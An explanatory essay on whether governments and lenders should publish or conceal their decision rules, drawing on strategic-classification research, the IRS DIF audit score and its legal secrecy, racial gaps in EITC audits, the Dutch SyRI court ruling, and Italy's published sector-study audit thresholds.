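Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform. They simulated borrowers who had to infer the lender's rule from examples of other people's requests and results. With few examples, secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate, and roughly half of the qualified borrowers were refused loans they would have got under a public rule. Even with 4,096 examples each, secrecy still added about 4 points.

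They also used Prosper's old social network to simulate borrowers who learned about the lending rule only from their friends and friends of friends. One of them would have got a loan if she had left her details unchanged. All but one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused too. People with fewer connections generally did worse.

The experiment simplified real lending. "Qualified" meant that Prosper had given the request a good risk grade, not that the borrower had repaid the loan, and the borrowers' responses were simulated. The simulated lender also designed its rule for fully informed borrowers and then hid it. A lender that could predict people's wrong guesses could design its rule for those instead. Ghalme and colleagues found an artificial population in which the price of opacity stayed negative however many examples people saw.

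### Publishing part of a rule

An office can also partly disclose its rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld study an office that publishes a set of possible rules that includes the real one, while a regulator limits how vague the set may be. They assume that people are risk-averse and change their inputs only if doing so guarantees success under every rule in the set.

Suppose the office says only that its threshold is between 50 and 60, and the true figure is 50. An unqualified person at 45 would need 60 to be certain of passing, can't reach it and gives up. A qualified person at 55 raises her score to 60, although she would have passed anyway. All decisions are correct, but people who start between 50 and 60 raise their scores exactly as much as they would have under a public threshold of 60.

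Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the threshold of a linear rule works like making it harder for people to change their inputs. It can discourage gaming, but it can't make the rule more accurate than it would be if nobody gamed it.

Uncertainty about the weights can also help to separate stronger applicants from weaker ones. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants have to prepare for both, which is manageable for someone already good at both but may be too much for someone good at only one.

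In an artificial dataset with two inputs, a rule designed without accounting for gaming was right 62.9% of the time once people responded to it. A rule designed for full disclosure was right 88.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when the office published two candidate rules and to 99.2% when it published three. The dataset suited this method unusually well because the researchers had used three straight lines to define who was qualified. Complete secrecy would not have done as well, since no single straight line could separate the two groups even if nobody responded to the rule.

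Hikri and Rosenfeld also used US census records from Alabama to predict who had a job, again with simulated responses. Accuracy rose as they allowed wider ranges for the weights, then levelled off. An intermediate amount of ambiguity worked best. But when they designed a rule for full disclosure and made the weights ambiguous afterwards, accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than chance in a sample where half the people had jobs. This second case is closer to what an official does when replacing the exact weights in a finished rule with ranges before publishing it.

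The social burden is harder to predict. If the rule is fixed, adding candidates can only raise the burden, because people have more conditions to satisfy. But the burden can fall if the office redesigns its rule at the same time. In another artificial dataset, the burden first fell as the number of candidates grew, then rose moderately.

All this depends on people being cautious. A fraudster with hundreds of claims might be willing to guess which of three possible rules is in use, even if two out of three guesses fail. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that people weigh the chance of success against the cost, and that they all start with the same beliefs about which rule is likely. In an example adapted from the paper, two thirds of applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a cost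 equal to three quarters of the value of being accepted. If the rule is public, all the unqualified applicants imitate and a third of decisions are wrong. If they think imitation has only an even chance of working, it isn't worth the cost, so they don't try.

Partial disclosure works best in that example, but it would stop working if the burden of imitation were less than half the value of being accepted. An organised fraudster probably faces a smaller burden per claim than an honest person who has to rearrange her life, so vagueness may deter honest people more than fraudsters. Choosing what to reveal is also hard in practice. Cohen and colleagues show that if people's beliefs can take any form, finding the best partial disclosure is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

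Podimata's survey lists further reasons for caution. Researchers have not agreed on a standard model of partial information. Standard methods can fail badly when people don't calculate their best response exactly, and people who misjudge the importance of an input may change too much or too little. Few researchers have tried these rules on real people with something to gain, though one team did so in Kenya.

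### When the decision maker gains from disclosure

An employer may benefit from publishing its hiring rule even if applicants then game part of it. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that tries to hire talented applicants by looking at two characteristics. One, such as relevant education, makes people more productive. The other only correlates with talent, and applicants who know the firm uses it can change it very easily.

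While the rule is secret, talented applicants stand out on the second input, so they have little reason to invest in the first, education. Once the rule is published, everyone can copy the second input, and talented applicants need more education to stand out. If education is much easier for them than for others, only they will get more of it, and the firm can pick them out. If it is only slightly easier, both groups get more education and the firm can't tell them apart, but it may still gain because the people it hires are more productive.

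A firm may have more reason to publish its rule when the easily gamed input predicts talent well, because that is when talented applicants have been neglecting their education. But in most cases where the firm prefers publication, applicants prefer secrecy.

A benefits office can't expect the same gain from every input. Timely income reports are useful to it in themselves, so it might gain if publication led claimants to rely on those instead of on a steady bank account. It gains nothing when claimants keep irrelevant details tidy. The argument is also purely theoretical and depends on the firm adjusting its rule until neither side has a reason to change.

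### Two older arguments about secrecy

Peter Swire, an American law professor, asked a similar question about computer security in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He argued that the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and defenders. Publishing troop movements helps the enemy and does little for one's own side. Publishing source code may reveal little that attackers couldn't find out anyway, while letting many outsiders find and fix faults.

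Swire also thought that secrecy works best against a first attack. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but if he escapes he can warn the others. Hidden defences lose their value when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, unless the defenders keep changing the defences. Fraudsters can repeatedly test a model that scores thousands of claims a week under the same rule, so keeping the rule secret will tend to become less effective over time. Secrecy is more useful for a new check that investigators plan to use once, on one suspected ring.

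In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compares exams with speed traps to examine whether authorities should announce what they will check. Suppose ten police officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, and the fine is £100. If drivers don't know where the officers are, the expected fine for speeding on any mile is £10, so a driver who gains £5 a mile from speeding will obey the limit everywhere, while one who gains £20 a mile will speed everywhere.

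If the police announce the ten miles, the first driver slows down there but speeds on the other 90. The second driver also slows down there, because the £100 fine is certain and outweighs the £20 gain, and that is ten more miles than under secrecy. Secrecy therefore works better on people who are fairly easy to deter, and announcement works better on those who are not. Lazear applies the same reasoning to pupils: those who find learning very difficult should know exactly what the test will cover, so that they at least learn that. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2004), an earlier version, adds that predictable tests also suit cases where checking is expensive.

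Tax offices must decide whether to reveal what they will audit, and benefits offices face the same choice about checking claims. A benefits office with enough staff to check many claims, some at random, and with penalties that people fear, can keep everyone careful by not saying what it will check. If it can check only a few claims and the penalty is small, keeping the checks secret will change little. It may then do better to announce that it will verify, for example, every change of address, and accept that people will take less care over the rest.

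## Rules kept secret: the US tax audit score and the Dutch welfare fraud system

For decades the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a secret formula to help choose which tax returns to audit. The Dutch government used a secret model to look for welfare and tax fraud until a court struck down the law behind it in 2020. Both governments argued that people who knew the rule would change their behaviour to avoid being checked.

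### How the IRS chooses returns

The formula is called the Discriminant Inventory Function, or DIF. According to its staff manual, the IRS (2006) sorts returns into classes, scores certain items on each return and adds up the results. A higher total means greater "audit potential", and employees screen the highest-scoring returns by hand.

According to another chapter of the IRS manual, the national office sets a minimum score each year, and each area then sets its threshold at the lowest score that will still supply its planned audits. If an area plans 200 audits and its staff usually accept half of the returns they screen, it needs 400 returns, so its threshold is the 400th-highest score. A taxpayer who knew her own score still couldn't be sure of avoiding an audit, because the threshold depends on staffing and on everyone else's returns.

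DIF is only part of the system. The IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed uses over 30 methods to find and review returns, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In fiscal year 2013, the division's main method for in-person audits identified about 1.6 million returns and selected about 77,500 (5%) of them. The IRS also has a companion score for unreported income, which it first built from audits of 1974 returns.

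To decide how much each item should count, the IRS needs to know how often returns of every kind are wrong. Ordinary audits can't show this because they mostly cover returns that already looked suspicious. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample, checking each return almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IRS did between 13,500 and 15,500 of these research audits a year from 2010 to 2014. Research audits made up about 2% of audits of 2014 returns.

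TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, thinks the agency should also use the results of ordinary audits to improve DIF. In TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), the IRS disagreed, saying its research data supports the DIF models. In TIGTA's *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income Pose Significant* (2020), the IRS agreed to document its search for alternatives to DIF. But it declined to do more research on returns with business losses above $100,000 and no business receipts, and dishonest taxpayers can read this in the report.

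The IRS uses a separate system, the Dependent Database, to choose most audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment that tops up low earnings for about 31 million households. The system selected about three-quarters of EITC audits for 2014, and no employee reviews its selections. It combines fixed rules with risk scores, and draws on tax returns and on records of births and child custody, which help show whether a claimant is entitled to claim a child.

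The IRS conducts 94% of EITC audits by mail and starts about two-thirds of them before it pays the refund, so the claimant has to wait for her money. If she doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally refuses the part of the claim it questioned.

The public therefore knows roughly how both systems work and what some of their inputs are. The US government has also said it doesn't take race or place of residence into account. But it withholds the weights, the thresholds and even a taxpayer's own DIF score.

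### How the score became secret by law

The law protecting DIF grew out of a dispute over research audits. Susan and Philip Long asked the IRS for all the data from its research programme. The IRS gave them its statistical tables but refused to release the underlying computer tapes, even with names removed.

In *Long v. Internal Revenue Service* (1979), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided largely with the Longs. The judges saw no evidence that the official tables covered every useful conclusion a researcher could draw from the data. They ruled that the IRS could not withhold the data merely because deleting identifying details was costly, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the risk of re-identification.

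In 1981, Congress added a clause to section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code. Under this clause, no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement" of taxes. A House committee cited the Longs' cases as the reason for the change and believed that confidentiality outweighed any legitimate public benefit from releasing such data.

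The government then argued that judges had no right to question the Secretary's determination. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Long v. IRS* (1984). It held that courts had to decide for themselves whether disclosure would do serious harm, and that the IRS had to prove such harm with detailed sworn statements. The court noted that the statement from the head of the IRS did not explain why releasing these tapes would endanger the formula.

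The Longs lost after 14 years of litigation. In *Long v. Internal Revenue Service* (1989), the Ninth Circuit let the IRS withhold the tapes it had used to develop DIF. The lower court had found that even part of the data could "easily allow educated insight" into the formulas. The IRS could also withhold zip codes from tapes it had already released, because the codes might identify taxpayers.

The IRS has a second legal protection in Exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act. It covers techniques and procedures for law enforcement investigations, as well as guidelines whose disclosure could help people get around the law. Courts disagree about whether an agency must show this risk for techniques and procedures too, according to a Department of Justice guide. The appeals court in Washington has called the bar for showing it "relatively low". The agency must explain logically how disclosure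 might help people evade the law, but needn't show exactly how they would do it.

An IRS lawyer advised colleagues that the 1981 clause covers individual DIF scores (IRS, 2019). In September 2025 a federal judge applied both the clause and Exemption 7(E) to scores that the IRS had blacked out of documents a taxpayer requested, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Grand Marina Invs. v. IRS* (2025).

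### The evidence for the government's argument

Kenny Wilder, an earlier litigant, had also asked for his own score. The IRS replied that if it released scores, taxpayers might work out the system and file fraudulent returns that scored too low to attract an audit. In *Wilder v. Commissioner* (1985), a judge of the United States District Court for the Middle District of Alabama agreed that this could well happen.

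The IRS's concern is mathematically sound, because people can reconstruct a simple sum like DIF from enough examples. Wilder's score alone would have revealed very little. But over 95% of US taxpayers use a professional preparer or tax software, so if the IRS released everyone's score, a large tax company could collect enough scores to estimate the formula for its clients.

It's less clear how much a cheat would gain. If he lowered his score by dropping a false deduction, he would also pay more of the tax he owed. Disclosure would help him more if it showed which false entries raised the score least, because he could then use those entries to hide the same amount of income.

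Neither *Wilder* nor the three *Long* rulings cites any measurement of how taxpayers responded to information about the score. The judges relied on the IRS's explanation and on their own sense of what a cheat might do. Other courts accepted much the same explanation in *Goldstein v. IRS* (2016) and *Palmarini v. IRS* (2019). These rulings show that judges find the danger plausible, but they don't add evidence about how large it is.

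Secrecy probably harms an honest taxpayer less than it harmed the simulated Prosper borrowers, because she can file a correct return without knowing her DIF score. An audit still takes up her time and worries her.

### The racial gap in audits

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, about 780,000 ordinary audits and nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014. The team included one IRS employee and one Treasury employee. The IRS shared its selection processes, which it keeps from the public, with members of the team but limited what they could publish. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.

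The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. For example, if 12% of people are Black, the odds that a taxpayer is Black start at 12 to 88. If the taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood are each three times as common among Black people as among others, the odds are multiplied by three for each clue. They rise to 324 to 88, a probability of 79%. The calculation assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which the researchers accept is probably untrue.

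They then used these probabilities to calculate the audit gap in two ways. Suppose two groups have 1,000 taxpayers each. In group A, each person has an 80% chance of being Black, and the IRS audits 20 people. In group B, each person has a 20% chance of being Black, and the IRS audits 10.

- The first method divides each audit between the races according to these chances. Black taxpayers get 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 audits per 1,000 and others get 12, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. This is correct if the IRS audits Black and other taxpayers within the same group equally often.
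- The second method draws a line through the two groups. The audit rate rises by 1 point when the chance of being Black rises from 20% to 80%, so it would rise by about 1.7 points between 0% and 100%. This is correct if each race has the same audit rate in both groups.

If Black taxpayers have a higher audit rate than others in their own group, the first figure is too low. If people of the same race have a higher audit rate in group A than in group B, the second figure is too high. Elzayn and colleagues expected both conditions to hold, which would put the real gap between the two estimates. They checked this using about 2.5 million taxpayers they had matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and both errors were in the expected direction.

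The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The audit rate for the whole population was 0.54%.

Much of the gap came from EITC audits. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, so any difference in how often Black taxpayers claim the credit doesn't fully explain the gap. The difference in audit rates was much smaller among taxpayers who didn't claim the credit. The Dependent Database therefore contributed more to the gap than DIF did.

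### What the model was trying to find

The researchers found that the IRS audited Black EITC claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. To find out why, they used the research audits to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit.

The main cause was a policy choice about which errors to look for. The IRS publicly reports that its main model for EITC audits aims to detect overclaims of refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Black claimants had a higher audit rate than others when the researchers chose audits this way, but a lower rate when they instead looked for the largest total of underreported tax.

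Suppose one claimant hides business income and underpays by $8,000, of which only $2,000 is overclaimed credit. Another claims a child who didn't live with him for long enough, and overclaims $4,000 of credit. A model that ranks returns only by overclaimed credit will put him above her, although she owes twice as much. In the real data, the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black, and returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

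Targeting total underreported tax would therefore reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those audited and find more unpaid tax, even with the same number of EITC audits. But each audit would cost more, because the IRS would spend more time checking business income and deductions and less checking children's eligibility.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) compares the type of model the IRS has historically used, which predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported, with one that predicts the amount misreported. Predicting the amount can spread audits differently across income groups.

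Elzayn and colleagues also found signs of a problem in the prediction itself, as the gap was larger than differences in overclaimed credits would justify. Proxies for custody and parenthood may be less accurate for some groups than others. The researchers thought the IRS might be able to narrow the gap without finding much less overclaimed credit, but the secrecy rules limited how far they could examine the real model in their article.

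The IRS had thus already disclosed the choice that turned out to matter most, at little risk of gaming. But neither that disclosure nor the exact rule could show how the choice affected Black taxpayers. To measure the effect, the researchers needed individual tax and audit data, and names and addresses from which to estimate race. The IRS could hardly publish such data.

### How SyRI linked people's data

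The Dutch system, SyRI ("system risk indication"), searched for fraud by comparing records from different public bodies. It had a legal basis from 2014. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

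Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project. A separate agency collected their files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the coded files with a risk model. When the model flagged someone, the agency restored the person's identity and sent the data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether the case deserved investigation. If so, the minister issued a risk report, which stayed in a register for two years.

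Nobody had to tell the person about the report. The government announced each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report on them, but they first had to suspect one existed.

The state told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely indicators, and compared the total with a threshold. The public examples included a bank balance that had grown very quickly within a year, and a person who had several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time. Unusual facts aren't necessarily suspicious, so an outsider would want evidence that these indicators pointed to fraud. The state said that the inspectorate had validated them, but it didn't show the court how.

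The Dutch state also refused to disclose SyRI's model or full list of indicators, because citizens could then adjust their conduct. It described the model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and denied using deep learning. The judges accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI didn't use deep learning at the time, but said they couldn't verify the state's description of the system.

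### What the court decided

Several civil rights groups and a trade union federation argued that SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court agreed with the state on several points. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state's figures, which included at least half a billion euros of welfare fraud, showed a pressing need. It also said the state didn't have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

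But an interference with private life must also be proportionate, and the judges couldn't tell whether this one was. They couldn't check the indicators, the model or how the inspectorate had tested it. A person flagged in a risk report would struggle to defend himself against it. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. The inspectorate's human check didn't reassure them, because its method was secret too.

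They also objected that no independent body reviewed a project before it began. Each participating body judged whether its own data was necessary, and no independent body assessed the combined effect of linking all the files. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The court held that the articles of law authorising SyRI had no binding effect.

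The ruling did not establish a right to see the model. The groups had asked for the models used in two projects, but the court refused, saying they could seek them through the administrative courts. It faulted the law for providing neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". This wording does not rule out a secret model under strong independent supervision.

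The court recorded the state's fear that people would adjust their conduct if they knew how the model worked, but never assessed how likely this was. Human Rights Watch (2020) therefore went a little further than the judgment when it wrote that the court "was not persuaded" that the authorities had to hide how the model works. The court also didn't find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, or decide whether the system broke specific rules in EU data protection law. It accepted that the government may use risk profiles to choose whom to check, provided there are adequate safeguards.

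The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case. Rotterdam and some other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, though Rotterdam kept running its own welfare fraud model until 2021. The national Algorithm Register did not open until 2022, and a typical entry in it for SyRI would not have let residents check the points and threshold that the court wanted explained.

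### How much gaming did secrecy prevent?

Neither case can show whether disclosure leads to gaming, because the DIF formula and the SyRI model both stayed secret, so nobody could compare people's behaviour before and after disclosure. The Dutch fraud figures measure the scale of fraud, and are consistent with secrecy having prevented a great deal of gaming or none. A low rate of detected gaming would also prove little, since people who game the score successfully are likely to avoid an audit.

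If its formula leaked, the IRS could measure gaming through its research audits, which include randomly chosen returns with low scores. If the share of low-scoring returns with errors rose from, say, 10% before the leak to 15% afterwards, that would suggest gaming, especially if the new errors were concentrated in items that added little to the score. The IRS would still have to rule out other causes, such as a change in tax law. Without a leak, the best evidence comes from places where people learned the rule, such as Italy, where the tax authority let small businesses see how much revenue it expected them to report.

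## An audit threshold made public: Italy's sector studies

In 1998 Italy began telling small businesses and self-employed people how much revenue it expected each of them to declare. Anyone who declared at least that much escaped one kind of tax audit. The scheme, Studi di Settore ("sector studies"), covered businesses with annual revenue up to about €5.2 million. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024) measured how these businesses responded in the latest version of their working paper, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*.

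### How a business learned its threshold

The Italian Revenue Agency and SOSE, a publicly owned analysis company, used past declarations to estimate how much revenue the businesses in each sector normally got from inputs such as staff, running costs, equipment and premises. A business's presumed revenue was the sum of its own inputs, each multiplied by a weight.

Suppose the weights for hairdressers are €35,000 per employee, €200 per square metre and €2.50 per euro of supplies (these figures are invented). A hairdresser with one employee, 40 square metres and €10,000 of supplies has a presumed revenue of 35,000 + 8,000 + 25,000 = €68,000.

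She learns this figure after the tax year has ended. Between February and May, the agency releases a free program called Gerico, which contains the weights for every sector. She enters her data before filing in June or September, and Gerico shows her the €68,000. If she had planned to declare €60,000, she can declare €68,000 instead, or file as planned and risk an audit. Apart from reducing that risk, reaching the threshold brings no significant tax benefit, and the agency can still audit her on other grounds.

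The agency also published technical reports on how it estimated presumed revenue, but businesses had to guess how likely an audit was if they reported less than that amount. *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known* (Santoro and Fiorio, 2011) puts the actual probability at around 4%.

Businesses could game the scheme because they supplied the inputs themselves. If the hairdresser leaves out €3,200 of supplies, her presumed revenue falls by €8,000 and she can safely declare €60,000. She loses a €3,200 deduction, but that costs her less than paying tax on another €8,000. Santoro and Fiorio report that audits of inputs were very rare until at least 2006. In *Disentangling Tax Evasion from Inefficiency in Firms Tax Declaration*, Ferrara, Campagna and Atella also warn that firms could evade tax by adjusting both revenue and costs towards a figure they knew in advance.

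The scheme could also be unfair to an honest business. If the hairdresser really earned only €60,000, she had to either pay tax on money she never made or risk an audit. *Taxpayers' Choices under Studi di Settore* (Santoro, 2008) describes the scheme as midway between selecting people for audit and taxing them on a normal level of income. Critics objected that presumed revenue was systematically too low, so many businesses could report that much and still hide income.

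Italy overhauled the system from tax year 2018, building on a 2011 reform that had offered compliant businesses more protection from audits.

### Who declares more and who declares less

Publishing a threshold gives some firms a reason to declare more and others a reason to declare less. Di Gregorio and colleagues show this with a model in which a firm earns y and declares d. It pays tax at rate τ on what it declares. If the authority audits it, it pays γ times the tax on whatever it concealed. Concealment also has a cost c, such as the trouble of altering the accounts. The firm chooses d to maximise

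y − τd − τγp(y − d) − c(y − d)

where p is the probability of an audit. This is pH if the firm declares less than the threshold and a lower figure, pL, if it declares the threshold or more.

Each extra euro the firm conceals saves τ in tax but adds τγp in expected penalties. If p were the same for every declaration, the firm would keep concealing income until the cost of concealing one more euro reached τ(1 − γp).

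Suppose the tax rate is 0.3, the penalty factor is 2, the threshold is 100, and the audit probability is 0.2 below the threshold and 0.05 above it. If concealing an amount e costs 0.005e², concealing one more euro costs 0.01e. Below the threshold, the firm conceals income until 0.01e = 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, so it conceals 18. Above the threshold, it conceals income until 0.01e = 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27, so it conceals 27.

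A firm earning 110 could conceal 18 and declare 92. After expected penalties and concealment costs, it would gain 18 × 0.18 − 0.005 × 18² = 1.62. If it declares 100, it conceals only 10 but has a lower audit risk, and gains 10 × 0.27 − 0.005 × 10² = 2.2, so it declares 100. A firm earning 140 can conceal 27 and still be above the threshold, so it declares 113. If its audit risk had been 20% whatever it declared, it would have declared 122.

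| True revenue | Declared if the audit risk is 20% for everyone | Declared with the public threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 62 | 62 |
| 105 | 87 | 87 |
| 110 | 92 | 100 |
| 125 | 107 | 100 |
| 140 | 122 | 113 |

All firms earning between about 107 and 127 declare exactly 100. A firm earning 105 does not, because declaring 100 would conceal only 5.

The table makes the threshold look worse than it is, because a 20% audit risk for every firm takes more audits than the threshold does. Suppose firms' true revenues are spread evenly between 50 and 150. With the public threshold, the authority audits 13.5% of firms, and firms conceal 19.9 on average. If it spread the same number of audits evenly over all firms, they would conceal 21.9 on average. The public threshold reduces concealment because the firms that declare exactly 100 hide less than they otherwise would in order to get the lower risk.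 Auditing 20% of all firms would reduce average concealment to 18, but would take almost 50% more audits.

### Why economists favoured a cut-off

Economists had recommended audit thresholds well before Italy tried one. In 1985, Reinganum and Wilde studied a tax authority that announces its audit rule in advance and keeps to it. According to Di Gregorio and colleagues, in this early theory a threshold generally raises the most tax if taxpayers don't mind risk.

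Under the best rule, according to Santoro and Fiorio, the authority audits just enough of the taxpayers who declare less than the threshold to make lying pointless, and audits nobody else. With a penalty factor of 2 and no concealment costs, an audit risk of 50% is enough, because the expected penalty then equals the tax saved. If the threshold is 100, a firm earning 80 declares all of it, while a firm earning 300 declares 100 and hides 200.

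The auditors then find nothing, because only honest firms declare less than 100. The audits are still useful because they stop the firm earning 300 from declaring 20. But once the declarations are in, the authority will be tempted to audit the firms that declared exactly 100, since those are the ones hiding income. If firms expect it to do so, they have less reason to declare 100. Italy dealt with this by writing the exemption into law.

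The American DIF score is instead meant to find returns that are likely to be wrong. In *Using Prediction Models to Design Tax Enforcement*, Paradisi and Sartori (2024) modelled a tax authority that predicts each taxpayer's income. Taxpayers in the model know how the authority uses the prediction. Nearly all the benefit comes from giving them a reason to declare more, and very little from choosing better audit targets. Under the best policy in the model, the authority also tolerates evasion by people with lower incomes who are especially inclined to evade.

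### Bunching at the threshold

The Italian data show that businesses paid close attention to the threshold. Di Gregorio and colleagues obtained 26.7 million files from 4.7 million businesses for the tax years 2007 to 2016. The files cover every business in the scheme up to 2010, and after that only those that had filed every year from 2008 to 2010. Each file records declared and presumed revenue.

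The files for 2007 to 2010 show strong bunching, an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. The researchers measured this by fitting a smooth curve to the declarations further from the threshold. The curve estimates how many businesses would have declared each amount if all had faced the lower audit risk. In the first percentage point from the threshold upwards, the excess over the curve was 9.56 times the curve's height, so there were about 1,056 files for every 100 the curve predicted.

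Businesses probably adjusted their declarations rather than their sales, since they saw the threshold only months after the year had ended. The agency could use the same formula for a sector for up to three years, but bunching did not increase in the later years, as it might have if businesses had learned to predict the threshold.

Bunching was also stronger where tax evasion seemed more common. The researchers compared Italy's 110 provinces using measures such as unregistered buildings visible in aerial photographs, households without a television subscription, and 620,000 anonymous reports of evasion submitted to a website. Provinces that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of the official measures had about half a standard deviation more bunching.

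The bunching estimate averaged about 9, and was about 5 points higher in sectors that sell only to consumers than in sectors that sell only to other businesses. Business customers report their purchases to the tax authority, which makes it harder for the seller to hide a sale. Self-employed people, who face looser accounting standards, bunched more than companies did. Bunching was also stronger where local income tax was higher, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

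These patterns suggest that many of the businesses at the threshold were hiding income. They don't show whether publishing the threshold made businesses hide more or less. In the worked example, the firms earning 110 and 125 both declare 100, but the first has raised its declaration by 8 and the second has lowered its declaration by 7.

### The 2011 reform

A reform called the "reward regime" gives better evidence about the overall effect. Businesses that reached their presumed revenue, and whose accounts passed several other checks, gained protection from additional kinds of audit. The agency also had one year less to open a case against them. The government told the agency to look harder at everyone else. Businesses should therefore have seen a bigger difference in audit risk between reaching the threshold and falling short of it.

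The government introduced the regime gradually, in 54 sectors in 2011 and in 155 of the 193 sectors by 2015. Di Gregorio and colleagues could therefore compare sectors already in the regime with those that entered later. They assumed that, without the regime, declarations in the two groups would have followed the same trend.

Businesses moved towards the threshold from both sides, as the model predicts. Those that had declared less than their presumed revenue tended to raise their declarations, and those that had declared more tended to lower them. The increases were larger overall. Over the six years after a sector joined, reported revenue was about 12% higher on average and reported profits 16.2% higher. The effect on revenue grew from 2.4% in the first year to 20.4% in the sixth.

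Profits matter more than revenue because most of the taxes are on profits. A business that declares more revenue can cancel out the extra tax by inventing costs, and reported costs did rise, by 2% in the first year and 20.7% in the sixth. But the scheme made this difficult. If the hairdresser declared €8,000 more revenue and invented €8,000 of supplies, her presumed revenue would rise by €20,000. An earlier version of the study, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022), suggests that this may be why profits rose along with revenue.

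The estimates for the last two years are the least certain. By 2015 all the sectors in the comparison had joined, leaving no untreated sectors to compare them with. The researchers found a similar pattern with a more robust method, but it could cover only the first four years.

The businesses in this part of the study were also unusual, because they had filed every year from 2007 to 2016. In 2007 they declared average revenue of about €241,000, compared with €184,000 for the others. That year, 52% of them already met all the conditions for the later rewards, compared with 36.5% of the others. Only 3 of the 24 sectors for skilled professions had joined by 2016, so the results may not apply to lawyers or architects.

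### Did disclosure work better than secrecy?

The threshold was public both before and after Italy's 2011 reform, which strengthened the incentive to reach it. The reform's effects therefore don't directly show what would have happened if the threshold had been secret.

Di Gregorio and colleagues argue from their model that each widening of the gap between the two audit risks raises declarations by less than the one before, because even a small gap makes many firms jump to the threshold. Suppose the average declaration is 80 when the gap is 5 percentage points and 84 when it is 10. The second 5 points added 4, so the first 5 must have added more than 4, and the average with no gap would have been below 76. On this reasoning, the rise in declarations after 2011 implies that even the original scheme did better than a rule with no gap and more audits.

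The argument needs several assumptions:

- The authority audits few firms of this kind to begin with. This is realistic for small businesses.
- The reform lowers the audit risk above the threshold by enough compared with any increase below it. The researchers think this is plausible because the main aim was to protect compliant businesses.
- Firms don't conceal too much. If true revenue follows a bell curve centred on the threshold, they must conceal less than one standard deviation of it. The researchers call this a very weak requirement, but nobody can check it directly because true revenue is unknown.

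They also assume that under a secret rule, similar firms would all expect the same audit risk whatever they declared. This is a simplification. American taxpayers don't know the DIF weights, but many probably believe that a very large deduction will attract attention. If Italian businesses had believed that low revenue looked suspicious, a secret threshold would already have given them some reason to declare more, and publishing it would have had less effect.

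The 2022 version estimated the effect of disclosure more directly. Di Gregorio and Paradisi used the amount of bunching to work out how strongly businesses responded to audit risk, then simulated what businesses would have declared without knowing the threshold. Disclosure raised declared revenue by 6.3% if businesses would otherwise have expected the high audit risk everywhere, and by 7.7% if they would have expected the low one. It rose because many businesses increased the revenue they declared to reach the threshold, while those above it concealed little more when their risk fell. These estimates depend on a model and cover only businesses that pay personal income tax.

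The evidence is therefore strong that businesses responded to the threshold, and fairly good that a bigger reward for reaching it led them to report higher profits. It is less certain how their reporting would have differed under a secret threshold, because nobody observed the same businesses under one.

### What businesses believed about the risk

The scheme may have worked partly because businesses didn't know how rarely the agency carried out these audits. Santoro and Fiorio mention anecdotal evidence that tax consultants told their clients an audit was automatic if they fell short, though the real rate was about 4%.

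In the worked example, suppose firms think they are completely safe above the threshold. A firm earning 110 that believes the audit risk below the threshold is 20% will declare 100. If it learns that the risk is 4%, it will conceal 27.6 and declare about 82. So publishing the threshold could raise declarations, but also publishing the audit rate could lower them again.

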